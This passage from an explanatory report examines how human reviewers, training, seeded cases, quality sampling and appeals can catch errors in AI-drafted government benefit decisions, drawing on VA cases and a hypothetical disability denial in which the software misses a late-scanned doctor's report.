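In December 2021, VA introduced software that collected blood pressure readings from treatment records and summarised them for the staff who decided claims. *Veterans plagued by errors in health benefit system due to computer mishap* reports that the summaries were sometimes incomplete and that the inspector general linked the system to errors in 27% of claims. VA told Fox News that these claims came from a prototype stage, and that it had since improved the system and set up a quality review with independent reviewers.

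A staff member who knew the rules on high blood pressure perfectly could still reach the wrong decision from an incomplete summary. To catch the error, she would have had to search the treatment records for readings the summary left out, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save her.

A well-written draft makes this problem worse. If it discusses three medical reports sensibly and quotes each accurately, nothing in the text suggests a fourth exists. Links to the file let a reviewer check what the draft contains, but they don't lead to evidence the software never found. To find that evidence, she needs a separate source, such as the list of doctors on the claimant's application.

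Agencies shouldn't assume that the software will pass difficult cases to a person. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an official when income records conflict or a claimant's hardship is undocumented, but it warns that systems often can't reliably detect the limits of their own abilities.

The reviewer has even less information when an error produces no draft. US law allows VA to pay death benefits to a survivor who never filed a claim, if its records show that the survivor is entitled to them. If VA used software to find these survivors and it missed a widow, no reviewer would receive her file. If she didn't know the benefit existed, she wouldn't complain either.

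Software can leave out part of an award in the same way. The VA Office of Inspector General found that the death-benefit software sometimes failed to pay a surviving spouse the extra allowance for a caregiver. The spouse gets a letter granting the claim and has little reason to suspect that the amount is too low.

Practicing on drafts can't teach reviewers to find people who have no draft. To find them, the agency has to sample from outside the queue, for example by picking deaths at random from its records and checking whether each veteran's survivors received what they were due.

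### How far the five conditions hold

| Condition | Evidence | Verdict for AI decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors can be established on a sample | Michigan, VA's auditors and the Los Angeles researchers all found errors by checking cases again | Holds for most facts and rules; holds in part for judgments of degree |
| Reviewers can see the evidence | The law students had the whole file, but VA's blood pressure summaries left out readings | Holds in part; fails for people the software never identifies |
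| Training covers the errors that occur | Michigan's wage averaging was common and easy to teach; Nevada's known faults had reportedly gone before launch | Holds in part, and may fail after an update |
| Feedback is specific, prompt and individual | VA's program records each override, but VA stopped reviewing them by 2020 | Fails at VA, though software could make it easier |
| Reviewers have time and power to act | VA staff made about 50,800 overrides in six months; Los Angeles court attorneys have about four minutes per case | Holds in part, because the power to act doesn't guarantee enough time |

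The first verdict is more favourable than it would be for the Swiss psychiatrists, who often disagreed about the same claimant. But checking facts still takes care. In Los Angeles, Worledge and colleagues had three trained people assess every case and used the majority answer. Before the majority answer was taken, assessors agreed only 88% of the time on whether the papers proved the date of the last payment and showed that the company had sued in time.

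The conditions also depend on each other. If the quality team reads only the draft, it can't discover a missing report, so nobody can cover that kind of error in a course or send the reviewer a useful memorandum about it. An agency with a weak quality team may therefore be confident in training that covers the wrong errors.

### A denial without the doctor's report

Suppose a hospital cleaner with rheumatoid arthritis applies for disability benefits. Her rheumatologist writes that she can use her hands for no more than two hours a day. His report arrives as a scan after the rest of her file, and the AI doesn't read late scans. It drafts a denial based on the agency's medical examination, concluding that she could work as a packer. The draft describes the examination accurately, and a reviewer signs the denial on 1 March.

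| Source of learning | When it reaches the reviewer | What she learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Course | January, before she sees the claim | A denial must address the treating doctor's opinion, and she should compare the doctors on the application with those in the draft |
| Seeded case | February, seconds after she signs a draft with a planted omission | She overlooks missing reports, and this one was on page 212 |
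| Quality memorandum | About a week after she signs, if the claim is in the sample | She missed the rheumatologist's report, and it contradicts the finding about packing |
| Appeal | September, if the claimant appeals and someone tells the reviewer | The denial was wrong, though she may not learn why |

The content of the course matters a good deal. From a general lesson on AI, the reviewer would have learned that drafts can be incomplete, but not how to check this one. After a lesson on late scans, she would have gone straight to the report, but the agency could teach that lesson only if it already knew about the fault. Comparing the two lists of doctors is the safest thing to teach because it works whatever made the software miss the report, although it fails if the claimant forgot to list her rheumatologist.

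The seeded case helps only if someone thinks to leave a report out of it. If they do, it is probably more likely than the course to change what the reviewer does in March, because she has just signed a draft she thought was sound and can see what she skipped.

Quality review can reveal a fault that nobody at the agency knows about if the quality reviewer reads the whole file. If the agency checks 5% of signed decisions, the cleaner's decision has a one in 20 chance of being checked. If the check finds the fault before her decision goes out, she gets the right answer without having to appeal.

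The memorandum is more useful to the agency than to the reviewer. Suppose the AI leaves out a late report in 400 of 10,000 drafts a year, and reviewers catch half of these. A 5% sample would contain about ten of the 200 they miss. Ten memoranda would correct ten decisions and teach at most ten reviewers. But if the quality team notices that all ten reports were late scans, it can search for every file with a late scan and find the other 190.

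Unlike anyone at the agency, the claimant knows that her rheumatologist wrote a report, so her appeal could expose the fault even if the course, the seeded cases and the quality sample all missed it. But the appeal comes last. By September, a reviewer who handles 2,000 drafts a year has seen about 1,000 more, and at the same rate about 40 of them left out a late report. The reviewer may also never hear of the appeal, just as many judges at the Social Security Administration never saw their remanded cases again.

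Whoever decides the appeal should therefore record that the report was already in the file on 1 March. Otherwise, the agency may assume that the cleaner won because of new evidence and that the reviewer had nothing to catch. Once the agency knows about the error, it can look for the cause, warn all its reviewers about late scans within days, and include the same omission in their practice cases until the developers have fixed the software. It should then test the new version on closed files with late scans before telling reviewers that they can stop checking for them.
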